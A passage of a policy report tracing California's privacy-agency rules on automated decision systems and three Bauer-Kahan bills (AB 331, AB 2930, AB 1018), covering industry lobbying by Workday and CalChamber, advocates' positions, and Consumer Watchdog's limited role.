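The weakness is in enforcement, because the employer is the first to judge whether its manager's review is adequate. An employer that decides the review is adequate sends no notice, and the applicant has no reason to suspect that software scored her. Commenters told the agency that businesses had used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on automated hiring tools. A manager could also meet all three conditions and still agree with the software nearly every time.

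At the July meeting, TechEquity, a nonprofit that works on economic fairness, warned that insurers could escape the rules by having doctors approve or deny payment. It gave the example of the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That figure comes from a ProPublica investigation, which found that Cigna's system let doctors reject claims without opening patients' files, as Gedye and colleagues noted.

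Reviews like these would probably fail the test for human involvement, because a doctor who never opens the file has not considered the other relevant information. Cigna's claims would more likely fall outside the rules because the agency removed insurance from the list of significant decisions, and refusing to pay for treatment may not count as denying a health care service. The CCPA also excludes information that the state's Insurance Code already governs.

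People often cannot opt out of an automated decision even when the rules cover it, because any business can instead offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer. For hiring decisions, an employer does not have to offer either option if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate. In that case, the payroll applicant could learn how the software produced her 41 but could not make the chain judge her application another way.

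The table compares Kloczko's main requests from 2023 with the final rules.

| Request in 2023 | Final rules |
|---|---|
| Opt-out from "fully or partially automated" decisions with significant effects | Partly granted: only for decisions without human involvement, in five areas, with broad exceptions |
| Notice of profiling, even if no decision follows | Not granted: some profiling requires a risk assessment, which the public does not see |
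| Explanation before the decision | Granted for covered decisions, though businesses may withhold trade secrets |
| The factors in a decision and how much each one counted | Partly granted: people can ask how the software reached its result, but businesses need not give the weight of each factor |
| Opt-out from advertising with significant effects, such as for high-interest loans | Not granted: advertising is not a significant decision |
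| No opt-out for spellcheck, spam filters and similar tools | Granted, unless the tool replaces human decisionmaking |

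## What happened to the three Bauer-Kahan bills, and what part did Consumer Watchdog play?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced bills on automated decisions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and none became law. AB 331 died in an Assembly committee. AB 2930 and AB 1018 passed the Assembly, then died in the Senate without a floor vote. Consumer Watchdog played a small part. Kloczko commented on AB 331 in an interview and covered AB 2930 in two articles. He wrote far more about the privacy agency's rules.

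The bills changed a great deal as they moved through the Legislature. The table compares four versions.

| | AB 331, April 2023 | AB 2930, June 2024 | AB 1018, early July 2025 | AB 1018, August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Makes the decision or is a controlling factor | Makes the decision or is a substantial factor | Makes or facilitates the decision | Profiles a person to make or facilitate the decision |
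| Testing | Yearly impact assessments | Yearly impact assessments, with exceptions for some deployers | Yearly evaluations by developers, plus outside audits | None |
| Opt-out right | Solely automated decisions, if technically feasible | Same as AB 331 | Most covered decisions | None |
| Who could sue | Individuals | Public lawyers and the Civil Rights Department | Public lawyers and two state agencies | The attorney general and certain other public bodies |

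### AB 331 and the right to sue

AB 331 would have required developers and deployers to send their impact assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department. Deployers would also have had to tell people about a system before or when they used it, and could not have used one that contributed to algorithmic discrimination. Deployers with fewer than 25 employees would not have had to write assessments unless their system affected more than 999 people a year.

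The bill did not define "controlling factor". In their 2023 bill analysis, *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)*, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the term to mean that a significantly different output would have changed the decision. Their example was a credit score that could outweigh everything else in a mortgage application.

Starting in 2026, the bill would have let people sue for any violation and recover damages and legal fees. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition of nineteen trade associations against it. The coalition asked whether one error in an impact assessment could count as a separate violation for every person the system affected. This was a fair complaint about the drafting, and committee staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan define a violation more clearly. The coalition also warned of conflicts with the rules that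 the Civil Rights Department and the privacy agency were writing.

Only four organizations registered support for AB 331, including the state conference of the NAACP and the advocacy group Oakland Privacy. Two policy committees passed the bill, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it, and it went no further. Kloczko told Wu that year that the privacy agency should not wait for the bill, and its failure supported his argument.

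### Workday's wording

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 in February 2024 without the right for individuals to sue. Her press release quoted Chandler Morse, a lobbyist for Workday, which makes human resources software used by more than half of Fortune 500 companies. Morse said Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development."

Workday had also been promoting a model bill, marked confidential, to lawmakers in several states, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Bills in at least six states contained a line very close to one in the model. That line limited the rules to tools "specifically developed and marketed" to be the controlling factor in a consequential decision, or specifically modified for that purpose.

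Critics saw two ways around this wording, which Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called "a loophole that swallows the entire law." A retailer that ranked applicants with a general analytics program could argue that it was not developed specifically for hiring. An employer could say that its managers made their own decisions, so the software was not a controlling factor. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that such an employer would not have to tell workers about the software. Without independent audits, outsiders would struggle to prove the employer wrong.

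Workday replied that the law should treat decisions controlled by AI differently from those in which an informed, accountable person stays in control. It also called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool". Its distinction is reasonable, but it has the same weakness as the privacy agency's final rules, because companies would judge their own reviews. Workday also had a direct interest in the rules, because a job applicant, Derek Mobley, was suing it over hiring software that he said discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday said the suit had no merit.

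The matching language does not prove that Workday wrote California's version. AB 331 contained nearly the same line in March 2023, about a year before The Record's report. Workday may have contributed to that bill too, or it may have borrowed the line from California for its own model.

### Who supported AB 2930

Workday and Microsoft supported AB 2930 in April 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Workday argued that a "wait and see" approach to AI was unworkable. EFF opposed the bill because it applied the same standards to government and business across very different kinds of decisions.

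Unions and consumer groups, including the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California, TechEquity and Consumer Reports, would support the bill only if it was amended. They wanted independent auditors, fuller explanations and a definition that employers could not escape by having someone rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. They also asked Bauer-Kahan to leave out the management of existing workers, which they thought raised problems beyond discrimination.

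CalChamber argued that people make biased decisions with or without software, and that better technology might eventually reduce the bias. This is a good reason to compare software with the people it replaces, and impact assessments could have produced some of the evidence for that comparison. CalChamber's coalition also wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, and wanted state law to stop cities and counties from adding their own rules.

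Bauer-Kahan accepted some of the advocates' requests. She replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor" in April, and by late June the bill no longer contained "specifically developed and marketed". It now defined a substantial factor as one "capable of altering the outcome". The payroll score could therefore have counted even if the manager had interviewed the applicant. But the wider test applied only to assessments, notices and explanations, and the opt-out still covered only decisions based solely on the software's output.

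These changes won the full support of Consumer Reports and several other groups, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) recorded in July. EFF remained opposed to the bill, and ACLU California Action also opposed it. Google objected that lawmakers should not set different discrimination standards for software and people. Bauer-Kahan partly addressed that objection by changing "unjustified" treatment to "unlawful" discrimination.

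Workday moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of earlier changes to the bill, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. Morse called it "disappointing". The removal of "controlling factor" was probably one reason, since Workday had publicly defended that distinction.

### The privacy board waits, and Kloczko reports

AB 2930 overlapped with the rules the privacy agency was drafting. Maureen Mahoney, the agency's deputy director of policy, warned its board in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) that businesses would face two similar sets of requirements, which could diverge further if the Legislature later amended the bill. She recommended supporting the bill if lawmakers let the agency enforce it and write rules under it. She also wanted narrower exemptions and an opt-out that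 covered decisions in which software played a substantial role.

The board discussed this on July 16, 2024, and decided to wait. Kloczko covered the meeting in Consumer Watchdog's *The Tech Bills The California Privacy Agency Has Eyes On*. He quoted board member Drew Liebert, who felt "a little uneasy" about the bill and wanted more caution.

Kloczko also explained the dispute over Workday's wording, writing that companies could say they had not "specifically" made their products for decisions such as loans or college admissions. He correctly noted that the wording had since been removed, and added that the agency had never objected to it. Mahoney's list of requested changes does not mention it either.

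He was less accurate about the bill's main requirement, which was that businesses assess their systems and give the results to the privacy agency if it asked. The agency could then have passed the assessments to the attorney general, one of several officials able to sue. He wrote instead that businesses would have to show the attorney general's office that their systems were not biased.

Kloczko gave a better account of AB 2930 in Consumer Watchdog's *CA Legislature Advances A Number of Tech and Privacy Bills*, a roundup from earlier in 2024. He wrote that the bill revived AB 331 and would force companies to complete impact assessments. The tone was favorable, but neither article formally endorsed the bill. Kloczko also did not use the July article to argue for a wider opt-out, although Mahoney's proposal resembled his own request from 2023.

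The Assembly had passed AB 2930 by 50 to 14. In late August, lawmakers narrowed it to employment decisions and left enforcement to the Civil Rights Department. Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file on August 31, as CalMatters' bill tracker shows, and it died there.

### AB 1018 and the concessions of 2025

SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored the third bill, AB 1018. It covered software that helped a person decide, even if that person had the final say. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 on June 2, 2025.

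The version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in July was the strongest of the four in the table. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), developers would have had to test their systems every year for accuracy and for worse effects on particular groups, and hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. A deployer whose system affected more than 6,000 people in three years would also have needed an audit. People would have been able to refuse automated decisions in most cases, correct wrong information and appeal. Violations could have cost up to $25,000 each.

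CalChamber (2025) called the bill a "cost driver" because it covered lower-risk software and businesses of all sizes, although its stated aim was to regulate high-risk systems. CalChamber's coalition told the committee that a bill against bias could require testing without requiring notices, appeals and opt-outs. The coalition added that there were so few auditors that existing ones could charge inflated fees. Lenders said appeals would require a kind of manual underwriting that the mortgage industry had not regularly used for nearly three decades.

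In response, Bauer-Kahan removed the opt-out, replaced personalized advance notices with general ones, dropped audits for deployers, and delayed audits for developers until 2030. The shortage of auditors was a better reason to delay audits than to drop them for deployers, because more auditors could have entered the market by 2030. Losing the opt-out mattered more to anyone who shared Consumer Watchdog's aims, since the group had asked the privacy agency for the right to opt out in 2023.

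The coalition's point about testing has some merit, because a test can protect people who never learn that software scored them. But a system that treats groups equally on average can still use wrong information about one applicant. Bauer-Kahan kept the bill's correction and appeal rights, which addressed that problem.

### The courts and other public bodies object

AB 1018 would also have applied to public agencies, and several expected high costs. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) cites an estimate from the University of California's health system of $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterwards. The State Water Board feared that the bill's definition could cover Excel workbooks. Local agencies' costs could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though this was highly uncertain.

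The courts were concerned more specifically that they might lose the risk assessment tools judges use when deciding whether to release people before trial. Universities, nonprofits and the state of Virginia developed some of these tools and had little financial reason to meet California's requirements. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the Judicial Council of California, the courts' policymaking body, shared AB 1018's goal of keeping people in charge of decisions but argued that the bill was too broad and ignored existing safeguards. The council opposed the bill unless lawmakers excluded the judicial branch.

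This was a stronger objection than a general complaint about paperwork, because the courts could not make an outside developer comply. But excluding the courts would also have had a serious drawback. In 2016, ProPublica found that COMPAS, a risk tool used in Broward County, Florida, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. Such errors can affect how long someone stays in jail.

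Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill again on September 5, excluding many uses of generative AI, which produces text and images. A week later, she paused it until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) attributed the pause to talks with the governor's office and other interested parties, and called it "not a retreat". CalMatters (2025) counted more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the tech industry's concerns had helped stop the bill.

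### The last ten days

AB 1018 returned on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session was due to end. The new version required no impact assessments or audits, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from the Orange County Business Council. It also tied most deployers' duties to an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection or much worse terms. Lawmakers amended the bill again on August 28.

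The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) still required developers to give deployers instructions and technical information. Deployers had to notify people that they used a system, but a general notice on a website was enough. After an adverse outcome, deployers had 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person could then ask which personal characteristics the system had assessed, where the information came from and which "key parameters" had disproportionately affected the result. The person could also appeal. The list of consequential decisions no longer included criminal justice.

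If the manager had interviewed the payroll applicant and weighed the score with everything else, even this version of AB 1018 would still have entitled her to an explanation and an appeal. The privacy agency's final rules do not cover that case.

Business groups remained opposed. The Orange County council acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but objected to another layer of state requirements and the risk of lawsuits. In a floor alert to senators, CalChamber (2026) complained that the bill did not make the attorney general the sole enforcer, give businesses 60 days to fix violations or override local rules. It also objected that the bill was not limited to larger businesses and would still require deployers to identify covered systems, change their procedures and train staff.

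Bauer-Kahan had already accepted versions of some of these requests. AB 331 would have overridden local rules on impact assessments, and both earlier bills would have given companies 45 days to fix some violations before a lawsuit. Making the attorney general the only enforcer would have been a larger concession, because the other public bodies could not have acted if the attorney general chose not to.

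AB 1018 was ready for a Senate vote on August 30, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *Automated decision systems*. The tracker lists no vote and no reason for the lack of one. Fitzgerald (2026), in *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed*, described a final week of "tumultuous debates and last-minute proposals". The bill died when the two-year session ended.

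Governor Newsom did sign a narrower bill, SB 947, into law, Alajaji (2026) reported for EFF in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Those provisions would not help the payroll applicant, because the chain never hired her.

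### Consumer Watchdog's absence from the lists

Consumer Watchdog is not among the registered supporters listed in the legislative committee analyses of AB 331 (April 2023), AB 2930 (April and July 2024) or AB 1018 (July 2025). It also did not sign EPIC's *[Support] AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter from 48 organizations that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of California.

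Consumer Watchdog may have supported the bills without registering, and it is unclear whether it took a position on AB 1018. In April 2025, when the coalition sent its letter to the Assembly, Kloczko was writing in CalMatters about the privacy agency's plan to weaken its rules.
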